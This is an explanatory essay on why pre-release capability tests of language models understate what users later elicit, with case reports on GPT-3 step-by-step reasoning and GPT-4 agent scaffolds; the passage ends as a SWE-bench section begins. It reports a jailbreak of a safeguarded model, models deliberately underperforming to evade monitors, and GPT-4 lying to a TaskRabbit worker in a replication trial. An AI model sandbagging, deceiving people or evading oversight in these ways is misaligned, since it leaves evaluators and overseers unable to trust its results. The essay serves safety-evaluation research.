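# How Users Find AI Capabilities That Pre-Release Testing Missed

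## What a test before release can and cannot say

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire their abilities in training, by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Because developers don't program each ability individually, they have to test a new model to find out what it can do. The leading companies run many tests before each release, publish the results in documents called system cards, and rely on those results when deciding whether and how to release the model. Some of the tests check for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons.

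Users have repeatedly found more than the tests reported. In 2020 people experimenting with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, noticed that it solved more problems when it wrote out its reasoning step by step. In June 2026 someone found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and the model was later suspended. The discovery lag is the time from a model's release to the first public demonstration of an ability or bypass.

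### The parts of a capability test

A capability is something a model can do when used in some feasible way, even if no one has found that way yet. Testers cannot observe a capability directly, so they choose a task and a way of getting the model to attempt it, score the attempts, and compare the score with a threshold.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through these steps for computer crime. They start from the fear that a technical person with no security expertise could use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Testers can't try that on a real power station, so they substitute a proxy task that is safe to run and on which performance should track the dangerous ability. Goemans and colleagues pick capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to exploit a flaw in a practice system to retrieve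 a hidden string of characters. Grading is easy because the solver either has the string or doesn't. To set the threshold, testers measure how well novices and apprentice security workers do without the model, then ask whether the model lifts a novice to the apprentice's level. The exercises may be poor stand-ins for real attacks, and a company in a hurry to release has a reason to pick tasks its model does badly on.

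Most of the trouble, though, comes from how testers get the model to attempt the task. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. The easiest method is to change the wording of the prompt, as in chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Testers can also build a scaffold, a program around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Or they can fine-tune the model by continuing its training on examples of the task. All of these are post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a trained model's performance without retraining it from the start. Under the most demanding standard that Goemans and colleagues describe, testers repeatedly revise prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until the gains become small.

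A test result is firmer when it shows that a model has a capability than when it fails to find one. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

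### Why a failure proves less than a success

Let s(e) be a model's score on a task under elicitation method e. A test measures s(e₀), where e₀ is the method the testers used. The model's capability on the task corresponds to the highest score that any feasible method can produce, so the measured score can be lower than the capability but not higher. If a later user finds method e₁, the elicitation gap is s(e₁) − s(e₀), the difference between the score that user can get from the same model and the score the testers got.

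A single success shows that a model has an ability, unless it got lucky or had already seen the answers, but a failure may only reflect how the model was asked. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them in several. The original 5% had understated what the model could do by a factor of twenty.

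Successful results also need careful interpretation, because a benchmark is only a proxy for real work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives reasons why benchmarks can either overstate or understate a model's ability. They can overstate it because they resemble the tasks that suit current training methods and leave out the complications of real work. They can understate it because thorough elicitation costs too much to repeat across hundreds of tasks, and because a model may be stopped by a CAPTCHA or a server fault unrelated to the ability being tested. Benchmarks also usually report average performance, while the best a model can do matters more for safety. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about a test set-up.

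*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) calls it a commonplace that tests establish only a lower bound on a model's capability, and adds a reason that holds however hard the testers try. In an idealised setting, where a model's reply depends only on what it perceives in its input, a model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can imitate a weaker one. If the imitation is exact, no behavioural test will expose it. Concluding that a model cannot do a task because it failed a test therefore also requires assuming that the model is cooperating. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of such deliberate underperformance, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors.

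### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. The simplest version for AI is the inability argument, that a model is safe enough to release because it cannot do a specified dangerous thing. Goemans and colleagues count a model as unable only if it cannot do the thing even with no safeguards in place. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument in which the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries.

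Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, break the argument into premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Testers have worked out how users, or the model itself, could bring about an unacceptable outcome if nobody restricted the model.
2. They have designed proxy tasks such that a model unable to do the tasks could not carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
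4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at the tasks.
5. The model will stay incapable throughout its period of use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The testers are "sufficiently competitive" with users, and with the model, at finding ways to cause harm.

The sixth premise is in effect that the testers tried at least as hard, and as cleverly, as anyone will later. It is easy to overlook because developers often leave the whole argument implicit. Clymer and colleagues doubt that testers can satisfy it directly, because a test team is unlikely to find the best scaffold for any given task. They suggest establishing a margin of safety instead, by showing that the model fails even much easier versions of the task, so that ordinary progress in elicitation would not make it dangerous. Alternatively, a developer can monitor that progress and withdraw the model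 if it becomes dangerous. This second option does not work for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw or update the copies.

Testers have an advantage over most outsiders with a closed model, because they can work with a version that has had no safety training and fine-tune it at will. They also don't need to find everything the model can do. For human misuse, as Barnett and Thiergart concede, only the abilities that people can actually elicit matter. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state. One reason, according to Goemans and colleagues, is that a state may hold a private collection of software vulnerabilities, and so have better material for fine-tuning than the testers do. The case for trusting the testers' results therefore depends on how well they estimate, in advance, what future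 users will be able to elicit.

OpenAI's safety framework treats any one-time elicitation of a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that quotes this passage, objects that such tests are meant to establish a ceiling.

### What records of use leave out

Developers of closed models can see much of what people do with them after release. These records can refute the sixth premise if even one user does what the testers thought impossible, but a year without such a case doesn't confirm it, because the records show only what users did with the model, not what they could have done. If nobody has yet thought of the right prompt, the records look the same whether or not the model has the ability.

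*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that runs a new model through simulated conversations made as realistic as possible, counts how often it misbehaves, and uses the count to predict the rate after release. The developer then repeats the measurement on real traffic. This is a sound way to check how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. But a capability depends on the most effective method anyone could apply, however rare. A model could show no sign of an ability in millions of ordinary conversations, yet show it when someone uses an unusual scaffold. The most determined users may also be the hardest to observe, because some have reasons to keep their improvements to themselves, and people can run open-weight models where the developer can't see them.

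### Found abilities, created abilities and failed safeguards

When a user gets a released model to do something unexpected, the model may have had the ability all along, or the user may have added it through further training. Or the developer may have known about the ability and relied on a safeguard that failed. Headlines tend not to distinguish these cases, though they have quite different implications for how well the test worked.

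*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) bases its distinction on "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within finite budgets of sampling, search and computation. The word "practically" is needed because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of text. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours within this set more likely, and as creation if it enlarges the set.

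The mathematics shows why the two are easy to confuse. Take a model that gives response y the probability p₀(y), and train it to earn a reward R(y) while penalising it for straying from its original behaviour. The best solution is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Training of this kind multiplies probabilities that already exist; a response with probability zero stays at zero. Yet a rare response can take over abruptly. A correct answer that starts out a thousand times rarer than a wrong one overtakes it once its advantage in reward exceeds about 6.9β, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. The test score leaps, and it looks as though the training created something. Li and Liu's check is to sample the original model many more times and see whether the behaviour already turns up.

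Harder cases involve long chains of individually unlikely steps, which a model may complete only with search or tools. Li and Liu place these near the boundary and lean towards calling them creation. For a release decision, though, a scaffold counts as elicitation, because users can attach it to the released model and testers could have done the same. Training on new information counts as creation, because no prompt would have drawn the result from the original model. In the list from Clymer and colleagues, a found ability counts against the sixth premise and a created one against the fifth. Some cases will be hard to classify, because accessible support depends on the budget allowed and has no single agreed measure.

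Safeguards, such as trained refusals or filters, stop a model from giving harmful help that it is able to give. A jailbreak is a way of getting past them, and a universal jailbreak does so across a whole class of harmful tasks. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Someone who jailbreaks Fable 5 into doing what Mythos 5 does openly has learned about the safeguards but hasn't discovered a new capability.

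Even specialists sometimes fail to separate what a model can't do from what it refuses to do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) puts a model that cannot cause serious harm, however anyone modifies it, in the same category as a model trained to refuse. This confusion can distort test scores, because a model that refuses a task looks like one that can't do it. According to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, OpenAI corrects for this in the GPT-6 Astra card by counting refusals as successes. The company calls the corrected figure a conservative upper bound on performance. That bound applies only to the set-up tested, and the model might score higher with another method.

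### Two statements from 2023

In February 2023 Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, told a conference on generative AI that a developer has to deploy a model "to a million people" before discovering some of what it can do. Gerrit De Vynck, Rachel Lerman and Nitasha Tiku reported the remark in a Washington Post article about Microsoft's chatbot. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) gives a fuller account. During training, OpenAI's staff had found that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python, which they had not expected. After release, they learned from a user's tweet that it could also build websites in JavaScript. Amodei said he worried about unknowingly making a model that was very good at cyberattacks.

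A few months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) named this worry the "unexpected capabilities problem", meaning that dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed both before and after release. They argued that there are too many possible tasks to test them all, that specific abilities sometimes jump as models grow (they acknowledged that others disputed this), and that users keep inventing techniques developers had not foreseen. They treated failing safeguards as a separate difficulty, the "deployment safety problem". Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so this was partly the industry's own view of its tests.

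Both statements date from when the evidence was a few anecdotes about GPT-3 and its immediate successors, and neither included an estimate of the shortfall. How large is the elicitation gap now that testers know to look for it? And do users find what the tests missed early enough for anyone to act on it?

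## Case report: step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3

People playing a text adventure game had found by July 2020, within weeks of GPT-3's release, that the model reasons better step by step, but many accounts date the discovery to 2022, when two research papers measured the effect.

OpenAI described GPT-3 at the end of May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues. In June it opened a private beta of its API, which let programmers send text to the model and get text back. Brown and colleagues tested arithmetic by putting some solved sums in the prompt, adding an unsolved one, and marking whatever GPT-3 wrote next as its answer. GPT-3 added pairs of two-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of three-digit numbers about 80% of the time, but it solved only 9% of five-digit additions and 29% of two-digit multiplications. It also solved only 21% of two-step problems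 with small numbers, such as 6 + (4 × 8). The test required GPT-3 to answer immediately, without writing out any working.

### What players found in July 2020

AI Dungeon is an online game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. In July 2020 its creator, Nick Walton, announced a new version called Dragon. According to the announcement, quoted in Mind Matters (2020), Dragon ran on a GPT-3-based model that the company had fine-tuned on AI Dungeon data. Few people had access to the GPT-3 API, which was still in closed beta, but readers could try a version of the model through the game, according to a blog post of 23 July, *GPT-3* (2020). Because players could type anything they liked into a story, many of the first public experiments with GPT-3 took place in AI Dungeon.

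Some players asked the game's characters to do arithmetic. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who kept one of the fullest records of early GPT-3 experiments, describes the result in *NN Inner Monologue*. The model failed most simple problems, such as multiplication, when asked directly, as the scores in OpenAI's paper would suggest. But it could often reach the right answer if the player wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Players on 4chan, an anonymous message board, did this with Holo, a wolf goddess from an anime series. An early screenshot also shows arithmetic in a scene with Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*.

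The earliest firm date for the discovery is 17 July 2020, when a Twitter user called kleptid posted examples of the method. Kleptid also reported that GPT-3 could be taught to test possible answers one after another, like a loop in a computer program. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* links to both tweets. It dates the 4chan posts only to 2020, so the discovery may be slightly older. The tweets appeared about five weeks after the API opened and seven weeks after OpenAI's paper.

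The idea spread quickly among enthusiasts. A user of the forum Hacker News reported that having GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses helped. Others found that breaking tasks into steps helped with Boolean logic and simple equations but not with rhyme. Gwern's newsletter *July 2020 News* (2020) mentions doubling the length of a page on GPT-3 that month to keep up with what people were discovering.

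The most detailed early account is Robertson's (2020) post on the forum LessWrong, *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, repeatedly taking the first number off the list and adding it to a running total. Robertson asked GPT-3 how to do this in two steps, and it explained the first step badly, then recovered with further prompting. Robertson then ran two separate sessions, one to return the first number in the list and the other to keep the total. The method worked, with two retries, although GPT-3 still struggled to add large numbers.

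Robertson admitted almost giving up several times while looking for prompts that worked. One reader pasted the opening question into AI Dungeon and got a useless reply that recommended a function called "recursive_sum()" without explaining it. Another pointed out that people would tend to share the examples in which a human was quietly doing much of the work. This is a serious objection to all the evidence from that summer, because someone who leads a model through a sum one step at a time, and retries when it goes wrong, may be supplying part of the answer. Nobody had yet counted how often the method worked without such help.

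Even so, some of these users had already recognized that a failed test doesn't prove a model lacks a capability. On the same day as kleptid's tweets, Gwern (2020) wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, another prompt or setting had eventually worked. Arram Sabeti (2020) made the same point that month in *GPT-3*.

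### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses a fixed amount of computation for each. GPT-3 had no private memory for partial results. To answer at once, it had to do the whole calculation in a single pass through the network. When it wrote down an intermediate result first, it could use that result on the next pass because it was now part of the text the model read. OpenAI later compared this, in its advice to developers, to a person multiplying 13 by 17. Most people can't see the answer immediately, but they can work it out by writing 130 + 70 + 21 = 221.

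Gwern adds a simple calculation in *NN Inner Monologue*. Suppose a problem takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability P, and a single error spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then

Pⁿ.

If an answer depends on five steps and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 99% per step, it is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. So if writing out the steps makes each one somewhat more reliable, the final answer becomes much more reliable. Gwern guesses that getting the same improvement from a larger model, without changing the prompt, might take more than ten times the scale.

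The formula may also explain why small models gain little. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete five steps correctly about 3% of the time, even if it writes them all out. The calculation is rough because it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never catches a mistake. It also assumes that writing the steps down raises P, which only an experiment could establish.

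Gwern suggests that GPT-3 didn't reason step by step without being asked because people rarely publish text that shows all their working. A model trained to imitate what people write will therefore tend to answer immediately, even when it would do better to work through the problem first. If that is right, a model's default behaviour is a poor guide to its ability.

### From a forum trick to a measured result

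The idea of having a model write out its reasoning was older than GPT-3. In 2017 Ling and colleagues had trained a model to write explanations as it worked toward the answers to algebra problems. The players found that a general-purpose model would do something similar on request. Alex Reisner told their story in The Atlantic in April 2026, under the headline "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". The players deserve credit for finding the ability in GPT-3, but "invented" is too strong given the earlier research.

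In 2021 researchers mostly studied step-by-step reasoning by training models to do it, and their first results were mixed. In March Hendrycks and colleagues published a set of 12,500 competition mathematics problems and found that making a model write a full solution before its answer lowered its accuracy. In September *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (Recchia, 2021) reported more success with GPT-Neo, an open-weight model modeled on GPT-3. Recchia taught it to find remainders by fine-tuning it on a relatively small number of worked examples of long division. In earlier research, a model given two million examples without worked steps had solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

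OpenAI published its own evidence in October 2021. Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to write out solutions. When they trained a version with 6 billion parameters to give only the final answer, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. A month later, in *Show Your Work*, Nye and colleagues at Google called the written steps a "scratchpad" and tested prompting as well as training. With a few examples in the prompt, a Google model with 137 billion parameters evaluated polynomials correctly 8.8% of the time when it answered directly and 20.1% of the time with a scratchpad.

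Wei and colleagues at Google made the method famous with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which appeared on 28 January 2022. For most of their arithmetic tests, they put eight solved problems in the prompt. The ordinary prompt gave only the answer to each problem, while the chain-of-thought prompt gave a few sentences of reasoning before the answer. The model's parameters stayed the same, so any difference in the score had to come from the prompt.

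Wei and colleagues also tested whether the model did better only because it produced more tokens, and so did more computation, before answering. They had it write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and this did no better than the ordinary prompt. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. Writing the reasoning first helped only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more, as one would expect if smaller models make too many mistakes at each step.

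In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the solved examples were unnecessary. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then prompted it again for the final answer. One of their tests was MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that each require several operations.

| Model | Test | Method | Answer only | With steps | Source |
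|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google model, 137 billion parameters | Polynomials | Worked examples | 8.8% | 20.1% | Nye and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | Eight worked examples | 15.6% | 46.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | GSM8K | Eight worked examples | 17.9% | 56.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | One added sentence | 10.4% | 40.7% | Kojima and colleagues |
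| text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | One added sentence | 17.7% | 78.7% | Kojima and colleagues |

The PaLM figures come from a later version of the paper by Wei and colleagues, because Google did not announce PaLM until April 2022.

### Was the ability there in 2020?

None of these figures comes from the model that OpenAI released in 2020. People often quote the rise from 17.7% to 78.7% as evidence of an ability hidden in GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues list text-davinci-002 as GPT-3. But OpenAI's documentation describes text-davinci-002 as a later model, made by taking a model trained to write code and training it further to follow instructions. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) put questions from a 2020 test to text-davinci-002 and found it less likely than the 2020 model to give absurd answers or wander off the subject. The size of the 2022 gains is therefore weak evidence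 of how far OpenAI's tests fell short in 2020.

The players' evidence has a different problem. Dragon was not quite the original model either, because it had extra training on adventure stories. This seems unlikely to have created the ability, since API users, who had the model without that training, reported the same effect. Gwern also argues in *GPT 3* that the extra training made the model worse. The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis used AI Dungeon to collect questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it answered half of them correctly. Some of the failures blamed on GPT-3 that summer may not have come from it, since the game used the older GPT-2 for the first reply to a custom prompt.

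Kojima and colleagues provide better evidence, because they also ran their test on the original GPT-3 series. The largest of those models also did much better on MultiArith when it reasoned step by step, although it reached less than half the accuracy of text-davinci-002. So the ability seems to have been there from the start, in a weaker form.

Step-by-step reasoning was also harder to elicit from the original GPT-3. In 2021, users were already trying the instruction "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". In one recorded trial, they defined f(x) as x times x and asked for f(f(3)). GPT-3 set out its steps but arrived at 27, when the answer is 81. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues tried the same sentence on text-davinci-002, and it was enough to get 72% on MultiArith. A single failed example can't establish much, and the tasks were different, but the failure is consistent with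 forum reports from 2020, in which a person usually had to guide the model through the problem.

By Li and Liu's distinction, the players found an existing ability rather than creating one. Later training made it stronger and easier to elicit. There was an elicitation gap in 2020, but nobody measured it at the time.

### What the case shows about testing

Samuel Bowman, of New York University and Anthropic, used the episode in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) as evidence that important abilities appear unpredictably. He wrote that people discovered GPT-3's capacity for chain-of-thought reasoning only several months after the model's broad deployment to the public. The episode does support his point, but his timing is wrong. The players found the ability sixteen months before OpenAI dropped the waiting list for the API in November 2021.

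The case shows that OpenAI didn't know, or at least didn't report, something it could have found with the model and tools it already had. The July discovery required no new invention after the May 2020 tests, only a request for the model to show its working. This doesn't quite support the stronger lesson others have drawn, that developers cannot know at release what their models can do.

Missing this technique looks more like an elementary oversight now than it did in May 2020. The blog post *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3* calls the technique "somewhat unsurprising", since teachers give students the same advice. But Hendrycks and colleagues tried something similar in 2021 and saw accuracy fall, and OpenAI didn't publish a measurement of the effect until October 2021. In May 2020 a tester might have tried hundreds of equally simple things, and nothing indicated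 that this one mattered more than the rest. A test team can now add step-by-step prompting to its list, but that won't help it find the next simple method that nobody has thought of.

The small number of early testers is a better excuse. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI had used GPT-3 before June 2020, and hobbyists found the ability within weeks of getting access. A larger trial before release might well have caught it. This is encouraging for developers and suggests that Amodei's figure of a million users is too pessimistic for an ability like this one. A few curious people were enough, probably because the game let them put the model in situations that a benchmark would never include.

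Nobody was testing GPT-3 for dangerous abilities the way companies do now. Brown and colleagues discussed possible misuse, such as disinformation, but OpenAI did not make the release depend on whether the model could do multi-step arithmetic. No one had made an inability argument in 2020, so none failed, but the later figures show how one could. If a company had considered 50% on MultiArith dangerous and had tested text-davinci-002 by asking for answers only, it would have recorded 17.7% and concluded that the model was safely below the threshold. Any user who added one sentence to the prompt would have got 78.7%.

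How much a test for dangerous abilities would miss without step-by-step reasoning depends on the task. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague and colleagues found that such reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. A test that asked for an immediate answer might therefore have missed little if it checked whether a model remembered a hazardous fact, but it could have missed a great deal if the task required planning or calculation.

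### Five weeks or nineteen months

The discovery lag was about five weeks from the opening of the API. The paper by Wei and colleagues, which named the method and made it widely known, came more than nineteen months after the API opened. Treating the publication by Cobbe and colleagues as the discovery would make the lag sixteen months, but they had specially trained their models, so their results didn't show what an ordinary user could get by changing the prompt.

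For most of that time the evidence was public, but it was hard to believe, and few researchers had reason to look for it on a video-game message board. One anonymous screenshot from July 2020 showed an AI Dungeon character using her wolf ears to explain formal logic. An enthusiast collecting impressive GPT-3 examples included it but warned that it might be fake. Even genuine screenshots left out failed attempts and gave no success rate, which a developer would have needed to revise its estimate of the model. Wei and colleagues reported a success rate and a controlled comparison that other researchers could repeat.

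A developer watching the forums could have tested the claim within days. Waiting for published research would have left it wrong about its model's abilities for a year and a half.

### How the trick became part of training

Once researchers had measured the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, they began training models to do it. In a method called STaR (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on many problems, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on it. Gwern notes in *NN Inner Monologue* that training on data of this kind had become standard by 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to write a long chain of reasoning before replying. The training used reinforcement learning, a process that rewards successful answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a similar method in January 2025. When OpenAI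 released GPT-5 that August, it advertised the model as having "thinking built in".

Users no longer have to discover step-by-step reasoning, and testers now have to make a special effort to exclude it. In 2026 Woodruff and colleagues estimated that the leading models, when they must answer without writing out any reasoning, succeed about half the time on problems that take three minutes to solve.

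## Case report: agent programs built on GPT-4 and its successors

Asking GPT-3 to show its working changed only what it wrote before answering, but an agent's scaffold also carries out actions the model chooses. After each action, it gives the model the result and prompts it for the next one, so the model can pursue a long task without a person typing every instruction. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and within about two weeks people outside the company had published agents that used it, though this time the testers had already built one.

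### The trial before release

ARC Evals was the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and later became a separate organisation called METR. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave the team access to test whether the model could replicate autonomously, which means earning money, paying for computers and installing working copies of itself on them without human help.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the scaffold as a simple loop in which GPT-4 could run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC ran the program on a cloud server with a small amount of money and a language model account. The tasks included tricking a particular person with a phishing email, setting up an open-source model on a new server and hiding traces of activity. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

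ARC could not fine-tune the model, however, and never had the version that OpenAI released. That version could read more text at once and was better at solving some problems, both of which mattered for the tasks GPT-4 had failed. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge the released model reliably. By that standard, the trial could not support a full inability argument for the released model.

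The testers tried to compensate by helping the model. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview from June 2023, Beth Barnes, who led the team, explains that GPT-4 had no good way to use the web, so a person acted as its browser, clicking and typing as the model directed. Barnes expected someone to build a proper browsing tool soon and didn't want the result to depend on the lack of one. Sometimes a person picked the best of several actions the model proposed, or corrected a made-up fact, to see whether the model would succeed if fine-tuning later removed such mistakes. This was an early attempt at the margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues recommended a year later.

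In the trial's best-known episode, which came from this assisted testing, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The log in METR's *The TaskRabbit example* records a good deal of human help, although many people took the episode as a sign of startling independence. The researchers told the model in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, instructed it to hire a person and gave it a TaskRabbit account. Later, when the model planned to pass a CAPTCHA to a copy of itself, a researcher replaced that plan with a hint to ask the worker. The model came up with the lie on its own, but it failed to log in because the CAPTCHA had timed out by the time it returned with the answer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) accepts that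 people heavily engineered the exchange, but argues that GPT-4 was fully capable of getting humans to do things for it.

In an update three days after the release, Barnes reported that the models could carry out several parts of autonomous replication, though not reliably, and called the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons".

### Two versions of GPT-4 in one scaffold

Later in 2023 the team published a more formal test, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It gave four agents the same twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack. The team considered these tasks easier than replication, so an agent able to replicate should have completed most of them. Testers overrode the models' refusals but no longer helped an agent that was stuck.

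| Agent | Tasks completed, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Pre-release GPT-4, with browser and delegation | 1 |
| Released GPT-4, with browser and delegation | 4 |
| Released GPT-4, simple scaffold without them | 2 |
| Anthropic's Claude 1.3, with browser and delegation | 2 |

The first two agents had nearly the same scaffold, adjusted because the earlier model could read less text. The released model completed three more tasks, so ARC's original finding had come from a weaker model than the public received. Kinniment and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's fine-tuning, which was meant to make the released model more helpful and less harmful, may also have made it a better agent, even though nobody was training it to replicate.

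The sample is small, and each agent tried each task only once. The team had also developed its browsing tool partly on one of the three extra tasks, which was to list the most-read BBC articles.

Kinniment and colleagues thought casual users who could not fine-tune these versions of GPT-4 or Claude were highly unlikely to get them close to autonomous replication. They did not extend this conclusion to future agents, because few people had yet worked on scaffolds and better scaffolds might arrive quickly.

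### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, posted a description of a "task-driven autonomous agent" on Twitter on 28 March 2023. He had noticed people using ChatGPT as a business "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company, according to Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023). A friend named the agent BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. Two days after Nakajima's post, Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small software company in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT to the code-sharing site GitHub.

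Nakajima then cut the program down to 140 lines, of which 105 were code. The documentation for *babyagi* describes an endless loop, and with the tools that other programmers soon added, the loop works like this:

1. The user supplies a goal and, if they like, a first task.
2. The program takes the first task from its list and sends it to the model, along with the goal and any relevant earlier results.
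3. If the model needs a tool, such as a web search, the program runs it and returns the output.
4. The program stores the result in a database, which serves as its memory.
5. The model proposes new tasks in light of the result and puts the list in order. The program returns to step 2.

LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a page of documentation for a popular programming toolkit, shows a run with the goal "Write a short weather report for SF today". The page doesn't name the model, so the run illustrates the program's loop but can't be used to judge GPT-4. The first task was to make a to-do list. Instead, the model wrote a short report of a sunny day at 70 degrees Fahrenheit, which was roughly what the user wanted. The program didn't check whether the goal had been met, so it prompted the model for more tasks. The model proposed looking up forecasts, then averages for the past week, then graphs and comparisons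 between them. When given a task to draw a graph, the model only described one, and the program recorded the description as a result. Asked twice for the past month's average wind speed, the model answered 3.2 metres per second the first time and 2.7 the second.

In another run, LangChain gave the program no tools. When asked for the current temperature, the model replied that it would check an online weather service, but the program moved on to the next task without doing so. Nakajima's original program also did not carry out the actions it proposed.

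People nevertheless reported some successes. Kahn describes users who had agents look for sales prospects, research products, prepare for podcasts, and write and debug software. Much of this evidence was videos that enthusiasts chose to post, so we can't estimate a success rate from it, as was also true of the AI Dungeon screenshots in 2020. One user gave Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity and called the result ChaosGPT. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets.

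Auto-GPT often repeated a subtask endlessly because it had lost track of what it had already done, and the user paid OpenAI for every repetition. ARC's four agents had also often failed by getting stuck in loops, and one of them did so on more than half of the tasks it didn't finish. When Will Knight of Wired asked Auto-GPT to find a public figure's email address, it didn't find the right one. All four ARC agents had failed at a harder version of this task, which was to identify two recent recruits at a company and find their email addresses.

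### Why this was not a missed capability

The first public agents appeared only two weeks after GPT-4's release, but they revealed little that ARC didn't know. Barnes's team had been working on such scaffolds since at least the summer of 2022. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* acknowledges that Richards told the team that the system card's description of the team's trial had inspired Auto-GPT. ARC Evals thinks a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, because LangChain had already been developed independently.

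Early users of GPT-3 discovered a method that OpenAI had not reported testing. GPT-4's testers had used the method, expected others to improve on it, and published their doubts. The main weakness of the trial was that ARC tested a different version of the model from the one OpenAI released. OpenAI could have corrected this by giving ARC the final version and more time.

Auto-GPT and BabyAGI were hasty first attempts, so they can't show whether the testers had fully elicited GPT-4's abilities. A better test is to keep the model fixed and measure how much its score rises as people build better scaffolds.

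### The same GPT-4, repairing software

SWE-bench, a test that researchers at Princeton introduced in October 2023, makes this comparison possible. Each problem comes from a fault reported in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and the report, and must change the code to fix the fault. Automated tests then check whether the fix works.

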